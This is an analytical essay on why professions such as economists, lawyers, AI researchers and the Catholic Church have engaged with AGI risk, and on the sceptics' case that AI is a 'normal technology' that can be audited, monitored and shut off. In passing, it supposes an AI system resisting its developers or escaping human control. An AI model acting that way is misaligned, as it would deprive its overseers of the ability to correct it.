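Grace observed that when one person leaves a smoky room, leaving becomes easier for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had made this idea precise in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Now two people are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

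If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. A reporter who saw both crowds would probably call one a mob and the other law-abiding, although 99 of the 100 people in each are identical.

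In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification, in which people under social pressure misstate in public what they want. If enough people do it, a government can look popular until shortly before it falls, because nobody can see how many others would join a protest. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part.

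Suppose the 100 people are economists who all privately believe that AI is dangerous, and each economist's threshold is the number of colleagues who must say so publicly before he or she will. With Granovetter's altered thresholds, one economist speaks out and looks like a crank, while the other 99 agree but say nothing. Strengthening their belief wouldn't change this unless it also lowered their thresholds.

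A signed statement can get around this. Suppose an organiser collects names in confidence and promises to publish them only if at least three people sign. The economist with threshold 0 signs, and so do the two with threshold 2, because each knows that two others will appear beside them. Once the three names are out, the economist with threshold 3 joins, then the one with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 have signed. The organiser has removed the risk of going first or second without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

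An anonymous survey could tell economists that their colleagues are worried too, but it would not name those colleagues. In the herding model, economists need named company for protection, because one signatory among hundreds cannot be wrong alone. A published list is also hard to ignore, because each economist who sees it knows that the others have probably seen it. Yudkowsky thought only an alarm could create this kind of common knowledge. The statement that economists issued in July 2026 could have worked this way, whatever the signatories had thought beforehand.

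The same reasoning makes a long list of names weaker evidence than it looks. The hundredth economist in the example signs because 99 others have, so that signature is little evidence of what the economist knows. People may also exaggerate their fear to fit in with a worried group, since, as Grace noticed, concerns often become signs of political loyalty.

### What experts say in private

All these theories allow for experts who are more worried about AI than they admit, but Yudkowsky and Grace offer little direct evidence that there are many such experts.

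Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. Those two may have disagreed and kept it to themselves, but they may equally have been bored or polite. He then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers. This suggests the panelists had sounded surer than they were, but they could have been overconfident without being afraid of looking foolish.

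He also cited a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was an even chance within 121 years. Others answered a similar question about every task, and their figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky thought the respondents had no real estimate and were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. A reader of the essay suggested instead that those asked about occupations may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent with the dates they had first given for several individual jobs. Either way, the forecasts differed by 77 years depending on the question's wording, so an anonymous answer is not necessarily a settled private belief.

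In a later survey that Grace helped run, the median machine learning researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. It is hard to give a chance that high and also dismiss the danger as science fiction. But researchers might give the same answer in public, and finding out would require comparing each person's survey answer with their public statements.

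Grace also asked her Twitter followers whether they more often feared being judged for taking a precaution they wanted to take, or for skipping one they wanted to skip. Fear of seeming too cautious was the more common answer, but a fair number chose the other. Her followers are not a representative sample of the professions, and the question was not about AI. More relevantly, some economists have since said that they feared seeming credulous, though people who have changed their minds may misremember having held their new view all along because it flatters them.

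### Telling silence from disbelief

An economist who never mentions AGI may be hiding a worry or may not have one, and better evidence is needed to tell which. An anonymous survey would help most if it asked economists both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they expect their colleagues' average answer to be. Their guesses about colleagues should be too low if economists are hiding their concern, and about right if they don't believe in the danger.

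The smoky room experiment suggests that early silence can also create real disbelief, because people who see calm colleagues conclude that there is nothing to fear. Anyone who surveys them later will find no private worry, even though they would have worried if somebody had spoken up at the start.

Researchers could test for this by telling a random half of the economists how their colleagues had answered, then inviting all the economists to sign a public statement. Those who had been hiding their concern should become more willing to sign without changing their own estimate of the danger. Those who had taken their views from their colleagues should change the estimate itself. Sceptics with their own reasons should change neither their estimate nor their willingness to sign.

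The timing of such a survey matters as much as its questions. Kuran noted that after a revolution, people who had gone along with the old government have good reason to claim they had secretly opposed it. If warning about AI becomes respectable among economists, many of them will say they had been worried for years. Only answers collected beforehand could show which of them are telling the truth.

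## Whether advanced AI threatens a profession's own importance

The reply to Fischer about elite fields gave another reason for denial, which is that advanced AI would make people in those fields less important. A senior judge, for example, matters because people bring some of society's hardest disputes to court. If advanced AI is coming, engineers and their employers will make many of the decisions that shape the next century, and the judge will have little say in them. The judge can accept this or conclude that AI is overrated, which is far more comfortable. People examine unwelcome claims more harshly than welcome ones, so the judge may sincerely find the case for AGI weak, and colleagues with the same stake will tend to agree.

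AI could lower a profession's standing in two ways. It could do the profession's work, as when a program proves a theorem, which is the greater threat to mathematicians. It could also shift power elsewhere while leaving the work alone. That is the greater threat to politicians, because a parliament could keep passing laws that no longer constrain anyone important.

### How professions compete for problems

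The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described professions as rivals for jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a kind of problem. Any occupation can get a licence or write a code of ethics, he argued in a passage that *The professions as an object of study* (2008) reproduces, but a profession also has abstract knowledge that lets it redefine new problems as its own. Doctors did this with alcoholism when they began to treat it as a disease. Professions can also lose ground, as the clergy did when psychotherapists took over much of the counselling of troubled people. (The handover was messier than it sounds. Abbott (1980), in *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life*, had already disputed the common view that psychiatrists simply inherited this work from the clergy.)

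On this account, a profession threatened by AI can claim part of the problem instead of denying it. Lawyers can say the real issue is liability, and economists can say it is wages. A review of Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, points out that his theory can predict where professions will fight over territory but not who will win.

Abbott's own research on lawyers shows that they protested when rivals threatened their work, rather than ignoring the threat. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and English lawyers with the state. English solicitors earned much of their living from transferring land, and a public land register endangered that income. In 1897 one of them called any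 move towards registration "a public calamity".

But lawyers could also lose important work without resisting much. By 1892 merchants in the City of London, tired of the High Court's delays and costs, were taking their disputes to private arbitrators. The president of the Law Society complained that arbitrators knew as little about law as about theology, but Abbott found little evidence of a serious campaign against them. A profession may not organise against a change if its clients leave one at a time, which could explain some of the professions' silence on AI.

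The Law Society president's joke is a small example of what sociologists call boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for the way scientists describe science to set it apart from its rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, wanted public money and authority for science. He stressed its useful, testable facts when arguing against the clergy, and its pure theory when arguing against engineers, whose inventions many Britons believed owed little to scientific research. Gieryn expected boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into someone else's territory, exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or frauds, or protect its independence by blaming outsiders for any harm.

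An economist who calls AGI science fiction is drawing a boundary of the second kind, but that doesn't make the economist wrong. One of Gieryn's cases is the fight in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh between anatomists and phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists were protecting their authority, and they were also right about phrenology. Gieryn refused to accuse the scientists he studied of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. People who work on AI risk draw boundaries too, and would become much more important if everyone accepted that the risk is large.

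### A subject that suited neither party

Political loyalty can have a similar effect. In February 2015 David Atkins, a Democratic activist, wrote in the Washington Monthly that policy specialists dismissed concerns about AI because they were inconvenient for both left and right. In his view, religious conservatives did not believe that people could create a humanlike mind. Fiscal conservatives expected automation to enrich shareholders, and cared more about the next earnings report than about the next thirty years. Liberals blamed rich people and corporations for the decline of middle-class jobs, so they disliked the idea that technology could be the cause. He thought concern about climate change at least suited the left, but no party had taken up concern about AI.

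Atkins offered no data. He wrote that AI scientists were "shouting from the rooftops", but the people he named, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were not AI researchers. His argument is still useful because it explains why a politician who doesn't feel personally diminished by AI might ignore it anyway, because nobody in the politician's party would reward the effort. He also expected economists to be among the last to notice, the opposite of what the reply to Fischer predicted.

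### What the status explanation predicts

If people deny AI's importance to protect their own importance, the professions with the most to lose should be the last to engage with it. Mathematicians, journalists and lawyers should then be slow, because language models can prove theorems, write articles and draft legal documents. Professions that can claim AI as a subject for their own expertise should engage early. AI researchers have the best claim because they build the systems, and clergy have a fair one because people already ask them what makes human beings special.

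Both predictions require distinguishing AI's importance from its danger. A profession could gain from AI being important and still have reasons to deny that it is dangerous.

### AI researchers

AI researchers gain standing if AI matters, yet they mostly dismissed its long-term danger the first time they considered it together. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their main American society, convened a panel of leading researchers, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel wanted to explain to outsiders why such outcomes were unlikely and to turn their attention to shorter-term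 problems. It still recommended research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

The panel took the second step of engagement, which is study, and came close to a collective position, though a reassuring one. Public interest partly prompted its work. Some panelists felt that outsiders had developed a sense of urgency, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", a supposed point at which technology transforms everything.

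Some of the report fits Gieryn's theory well. Horvitz and Selman contrasted the experts with the public, futurists and science-fiction writers. They expected AI to greatly benefit medicine, education and science, and thought it unlikely to escape control. Gieryn had found a similar pair of claims in a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Its panel stressed the practical value of university research when arguing for funds, and separated research from technology when arguing against secrecy rules. In each case the two claims could both be true, but they were also the claims most likely to bring a field money and keep regulators away.

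The panel also had a good reason for its view, since AI had made slow progress and researchers openly called it disappointing. About five years later, many of them had changed their minds. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman attributed the change to a series of events, mainly that machine perception was finally starting to work. He also recalled that the earlier warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist.

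In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Horvitz and Selman. It was a collective position, but a mild one that did not mention extinction. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

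The profession remained divided. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in the survey that Yudkowsky had cited in 2017. So the typical private estimate had hardly moved between the two surveys, while public warnings had become much stronger. Silence explains this better than denial does, because researchers who had convinced themselves that AI was safe should have given lower figures in the first survey. (The wording of such questions affects the answers, so the match may be partly luck.)

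The status explanation becomes more plausible if researchers dismissed the danger to avoid regulation rather than because they feared for their importance, but this doesn't fit the timing well. They had far more to lose from regulation in 2023, when they signed the starkest warning, than in 2009, because companies were spending vastly more on AI. One could reply that calling AI dangerous also makes its builders look powerful. But if self-interest can explain why researchers dismissed the danger in 2009 and why they proclaimed it in 2023, it doesn't help us predict which they will do.

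### Lawyers and journalists

Lawyers began studying advanced AI long before the AAAI panel met. In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could have constitutional rights. He was responding to an academic debate about whether machines could think, not to a product. One article does not show that the profession was interested. But very capable machines gave law a new kind of person to consider, so a legal scholar could evidently take them seriously without feeling that they made law irrelevant.

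AI researchers later invited lawyers to contribute. A subgroup of the 2009 panel discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen, and saw value in involving legal scholars. In February 2023 the American Bar Association adopted a resolution asking AI developers to keep their systems under human authority and to accept responsibility for the harm they cause. The resolution was a collective position on AI in general, and it dealt with accountability, which lawyers have always regarded as their own subject.

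By 2026 law firms were also selling advice on AI. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), part of the firm's AI Watch series, summarised the economists' statement of July 2026 seventeen days after its release. Such a note is partly marketing and is little evidence of how worried the firm's partners are. But it shows why lawyers need not deny AI's importance. Even if AI takes over routine drafting, every new rule about AI creates work for somebody who can interpret it. The note covers jobs and institutions but not loss of control.

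If people ignore threats to their own importance, journalists should also have been slow to take advanced AI seriously, but newspapers reported the danger early. AAAI's page about its 2009 panel lists a *New York Times* article from that year. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and the panel's co-chair, Eric Horvitz, provides the best count of mentions, based on thirty years of that newspaper's coverage. They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had always been more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about loss of control had grown in recent years.

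This is the first step, mentioning a risk, and it is easy for journalists to take. A reporter can cover a meeting of scientists without agreeing with them, and an alarming claim makes a good story whether or not it threatens the reporter's job. The count also ends in 2016, before AI could write a passable news article, so it is weak evidence of how journalists behave once AI threatens their own work. The early coverage most likely began because well-known people had started to give warnings.

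### The Catholic Church

The clergy's record on AI comes mostly from the Catholic Church, which is hierarchical. A pope can take a position for more than a billion Catholics without collecting signatures, so the problem of who speaks first barely arises. Priests and ministers in other churches may think quite differently.

According to the ethicist Alexander Filipović, popes and Vatican offices had discussed AI for several years before the Vatican published its first long doctrinal text on it, *Antiqua et nova* (2025). The introduction cites recent progress in AI as a reason for writing. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the Vatican defined AGI as a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. It added that some people were tempted to look to AI for meaning and fulfilment, which they could truly find only in God. In a very clear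 example of Abbott's argument, the Vatican treated AI as a competitor for one of the Church's oldest responsibilities and publicly defended that responsibility.

A later text from the Vatican's theological commission went further on control, warning that AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control". The magazine Compact, which quotes the warning in *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, called it the first substantial mention of AGI in official Catholic teaching, although the 2025 note had already defined the term.

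Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter with high teaching authority. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (Vatican, 2026) on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV wanted to connect AI with the Church's teaching on labour more than he was responding to any particular event. On 16 May he set up a commission on AI that includes seven Vatican institutions (Spadaro, 2026). The encyclical is a collective position, and the commission will amount to the fourth step if it gets its own staff and money.

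But the encyclical does not discuss AGI. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complained that it read like an AI ethics paper from 2022, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and control of data, and that it offered retraining as an answer to mass unemployment. Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, criticised it for omitting the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence, though he conceded that other writers on AI ethics often omit it too. Transformer thought the 2025 note had been bolder, but the difference is smaller than it suggested, because the note used "existential risk" to refer to autonomous weapons, as Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) made clear.

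Leo's first encyclical, which was about AI, probably omitted AGI because the subject falls outside the Church's traditional authority. According to The Immanent Frame, a site for scholarship on religion, the encyclical "reframes AI risks" in terms of Catholic principles such as human dignity and the common good. The Church has centuries of teaching on work and war to apply, but none on how to correct a machine that resists correction. Leo may also have thought AGI too speculative for a document meant to last. Ignorance cannot explain the omission, since Vatican theologians had already written about AGI, and neither can a general wish to play down AI, since Leo devoted his first encyclical to it.

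### Mathematicians and economists face their own exposure

Mathematicians are the best test of whether people deny a threat to their own skill. By 2026 AI was plainly doing their work. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many had proofs that a computer could check, though OpenAI warned that others might contain errors. Yet mathematicians had started measuring the threat before then. More than 60 of them helped the research group Epoch AI write FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics published in November 2024. AI's improvement on easier tests prompted this work, which addressed what AI could do more than what harm it might cause.

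In the autumn of 2026 *The Economist* published a report on AI in economics, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. In it the economic theorist Ben Golub suggested that economists' anxiety might be less existential than mathematicians'. His comment is weak evidence about mathematicians, since he is an economist, but anxiety in either profession would be surprising if its members were in denial about AI.

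The report mainly covered economists' own work. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies and write up the results. One paper found that Switzerland's ban on second homes had reduced investment in construction. Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers. Every one contained an error, and 842 contained a severe one.

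*The Economist* asked Refine, a research-checking firm that Golub founded, to examine 100 randomly chosen papers that the top-five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models flagged 4,158 issues, and a human reviewer looked over the serious ones. One paper in ten had a grave error. This 10% rate is not directly comparable with the 84% figure, because the journal papers had already been through refereeing and revision, and the two checks used different procedures and perhaps different standards for a serious error. With only 100 papers sampled, the true rate for the journals could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

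Other results suggest that economists' advantage lies in choosing questions. One comparison found that the project's papers differed from published ones mostly in ideas, not execution. But the advantage may not last. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. About half the discrepancies came from problems with the AI's work and half from problems with the original work, and the original work's share was larger when the model was better.

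These findings are awkward for economists because AI is now learning the precise methods that, as Akerlof complained, earn them standing in the profession. Dani Rodrik of Harvard told *The Economist* that economists should think of AI as a co-author, but that it cannot yet replace them because much remains uncertain about the right models and research frame. Gieryn would expect economists to start describing economics as a matter of judgement now that a machine can run the regressions. They may sincerely believe that description, since the evidence supports it for now.

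Economists have run experiments on their own exposure to AI and published the unflattering results. They are also adapting. About a quarter of the working papers filed in July with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research organisation, contained AI-assisted writing. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage low-quality papers. But these efforts concern adoption and the future of the profession, not whether advanced AI is safe.

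### How much status explains

| Profession | First serious engagement | Step | Likely trigger | Part of the problem it took up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 1992 article on legal personhood | Study, by one scholar | Academic debate about thinking machines | Rights and responsibility |
| AI researchers | 2009 AAAI panel | Study, with a sceptical conclusion | Public interest in the singularity | Reliability of complex systems |
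| Journalists | 2009 coverage of the panel | Mention | Scientists' own discussion | Other people's warnings |
| Mathematicians | 2024 test of AI's ability | Study | Progress on easier tests | AI's skill at mathematics |
| Catholic clergy | 2025 doctrinal note | Collective position | Recent progress in AI | Dignity, work and meaning |

The professions did not engage with AI in the order that the status explanation predicts. Lawyers and journalists had plenty to lose but engaged early, while the clergy, who could claim part of the problem as their own, were the last to publish a long text on it. Five professions are too few to settle the matter, and other definitions of "serious" would change the order. Requiring a collective position, for instance, would put AI researchers first. Still, none of these cases shows the people most exposed to AI being the most dismissive of it, the pattern that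 would distinguish wounded pride from ordinary caution.

Jurisdiction better explains what each profession chose to discuss. Lawyers took up accountability, the Church dignity, and economists are studying the quality of economics papers. Career rewards also encourage people to stay within their field, because they win promotion for work their colleagues can judge, but such rewards cannot explain a pope's choices. Loss of control over AI falls outside most professions' expertise, so it can go unexamined even when every profession is discussing AI.

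Career rewards don't explain all of the scorn, and status may explain some of the rest, since a joke about AGI makes the economist who tells it look serious and those who believe in AGI look like amateurs. But economists might also tell the joke because they fear looking foolish or because they sincerely doubt AGI. The AAAI panel had specific reasons for its doubts in 2009, and many AI researchers changed their minds once computers began to recognize images.

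## The case that caution was reasonable

The economists and officers who doubted AGI may have judged the evidence correctly. If so, there is no need to attribute their doubts to career interests or pride.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan put AI's effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but expected it to take decades. Their argument supports people who doubted that AGI would change everything suddenly, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI. Even if he and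 Kapoor are right, a thirty-year economic forecast that leaves AI out has missed something very large.

### Slow change, with people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's spread through the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work to benefit from them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The gains came some forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

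Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Counts of users can also overstate how much AI is used at work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

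In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the thing to worry about is an AI system's power, and that people can decide how much power it gets. They can audit and monitor the system, restrict its access and install automatic shut-offs, none of which requires the system to have good aims. Competition can make companies careless, as it did in the early steamboat and meatpacking industries, but Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can stop this. They explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so an officer would need a separate argument to apply their conclusion to it.

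By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help. He took that possibility seriously but denied that it would suddenly put everyone out of work, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years no matter how clever the drug's designer is. His team had also found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds on the same 70% of tasks every time is useful for those tasks, while one that might fail at any task 30% of the time is not much use without supervision.

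The slow-adoption argument is much weaker when applied to deliberate harm. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers has no workforce to retrain. Kapoor and Narayanan propose strengthening defences throughout society, which may or may not happen in time. An AI system that resisted its developers could also do damage from inside their computers before it had any customers. A finance ministry could reasonably use the slow-adoption argument to plan for gradual job losses, but it would need other reasons not to worry about cyberattacks or loss of control.

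### Too much attention

Some critics think governments have already paid AGI too much attention. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued that policymakers were adopting the technology industry's goals as their own. In this account, AGI appeals to politicians because it seems to offer one solution to many hard problems. The term also has no fixed meaning. In one interview, the columnist Ezra Klein and a former White House adviser used several definitions before settling on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that, as Salvaggio pointed out, a calculator meets.

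The main evidence was an AAAI survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is a good reason to doubt companies that claimed scaling was enough. But the question was about current approaches, not timing, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to succeed within five years. The survey therefore does not establish the claim in the article's title.

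Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cited the same survey four months later but described policymakers in the opposite way, as inclined to dismiss the danger. It noted with approval that the international summit in Paris that year had moved away from existential risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, because governments were treating AGI as a prize worth pursuing while setting aside the possibility that it was dangerous.

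Salvaggio noted that investment in AI depends heavily on the promise of AGI, which gives companies a reason to present each new model as a step towards it. Companies can also profit from fear. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some chief executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen's own motives deserve the same suspicion, because he invests in AI and may gain if governments leave it alone. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the people who raised the alarm, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google over his fears about AI.

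Fisher and Severini offer a better defence of the doubters. They argue that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly because they hold different beliefs about how technology has changed over history, and only partly because of technical facts. A historian or an economist may know more about that history than a computer scientist does, and is entitled to disagree with one. The same reasoning also gives historians and economists less excuse for leaving the subject to engineers.

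### A century of early forecasts

Experienced people had also heard such forecasts before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. About a decade ago Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has since grown.

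A judge who has seen four such forecasts fail should trust the fifth forecaster less. But the failures are weak evidence about when AGI will come, because forecasts for 1970 or 2023 would have failed whether the true date was 2030 or 2130. People also remember the extravagant forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay describing the world up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed about the technology but thought his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded.

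### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Nobody can investigate every warning. Economists call it rational inattention when people choose to ignore information that is likely to be worth less than the time and money needed to gather it. By this standard, a warning is worth investigating only if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the loss that investigating could avoid, exceeds the value of the time and money the investigation would take.

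Suppose a finance ministry receives 200 warnings a year, and studying one costs £100,000. One warning in a thousand is right, and studying it in time saves £50 million. (These figures are invented.) Each study then saves £50,000 on average, half its cost. If the ministry studied every warning, it would spend £20 million a year to save an average of £10 million, and in 82% of years none of the warnings would be right. Ignoring them all is the better policy, even though the ministry will eventually ignore one that is right.

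Now suppose one of the warnings is about AI. It is no more credible than the others, but the possible loss is £1 trillion. A study would let the government avoid only 1% of that loss, or £10 billion. Restricting AI development would avoid 20%, or £200 billion, but would cost £50 billion.

| Decision | Avoidable loss | Expected saving at a 0.1% chance | Cost | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
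| Study an ordinary warning | £50 million | £50,000 | £100,000 | 0.2% |
| Study the AI warning | £10 billion | £10 million | £100,000 | 0.001% |
| Restrict AI development | £200 billion | £200 million | £50 billion | 25% |

Studying the AI warning is worth a hundred times its cost, while restricting AI is worth far less than its cost. An official who thinks the danger is very unlikely can therefore reasonably oppose restrictions, but needs a different reason to oppose a study. The study could also raise or lower the estimated chance of danger, which an official would want to know before deciding on restrictions.

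Anyone can attach an enormous loss to a warning, so if the ministry studied every claim of a trillion-pound disaster, it would soon receive a great many of them. It can first pay someone to spend an afternoon checking whether the supposed danger has a plausible mechanism, and drop the warnings that fail.

The probabilities may also be worthless. In a 2024 essay listed among their main work in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. This objection is strongest against drastic measures. With the figures above, a government would need to know whether the chance was nearer 5% or 50% before restricting AI. To refuse even a study, it would need to be confident that the chance was below one in 100,000, which also requires an estimate.

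The rule gives individuals more freedom than institutions to ignore AGI. One study can serve a whole profession, so a tax lawyer in private practice can ignore AGI and expect a bar association or law faculty to study it. But if every institution also expects someone else to do the study, it won't get done.

### What forecasters expected of AI

The sceptics have a poor record of predicting AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened. Three of the four questions about AI covered its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth covered a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad,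 a contest for the best school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The four misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would probably get all of them wrong. But people who knew more about the subject did better than gifted generalists, which is awkward for professions that relied on general good sense. However, participants' accuracy on near-term questions did not predict how worried they were about long-term catastrophe, and a forecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad is not necessarily wrong about extinction.

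In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Brookings made a similar error in July 2025, when it claimed that AI was no longer improving exponentially, as it had in 2022 and 2023, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Within a year, AI had reached the limit of what METR's tests could reliably measure. Kirgis and colleagues tested the research claim in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents problems from two finished but unpublished papers, so that the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Brookings had underestimated AI as a technician,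 but its doubts about AI as an independent researcher have held up better.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think test scores measure usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memory, and much of a lawyer's work is making judgements that have no single correct answer. In their guide they wrote that a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This follows from their theory, which locates the delays outside the laboratory. It also means that only economic evidence, or a discontinuity such as self-improvement, can count heavily against their view. A government that waits for economic evidence will have less time to act.

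Narayanan and Kapoor did make one testable prediction about AI's abilities, that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that charitable gifts, which people often make willingly, are a poor test of dangerous persuasion. But victims of dangerous persuasion often act willingly too, like an employee who gives a password to a convincing caller, thinking it is part of the job.

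### Jobs and growth

The sceptics' predictions about the economy have been more accurate. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that the economy looked much as they had predicted. American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

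This refutes the expectation of mass unemployment by now. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because a technology that takes decades to spread and one about to transform the economy could look much the same in their first few years. Averages can also hide losses in particular occupations. The 2025 essay named translators among the few groups that had already suffered substantial job losses, but in his 2026 talk Narayanan described their employment as more or less stable. Since the framework's own proponents read the evidence on one occupation so differently a year apart, nobody should put much weight on any single job.

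Forecasts about society went wrong in both directions. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor this had not happened by September 2025. Few foresaw that chatbots would encourage delusions in some users. A lawyer or an economist in 2022 could therefore have badly misjudged what AI would be able to do and still been roughly right about how much the economy would change by 2026.

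### What interest rates imply

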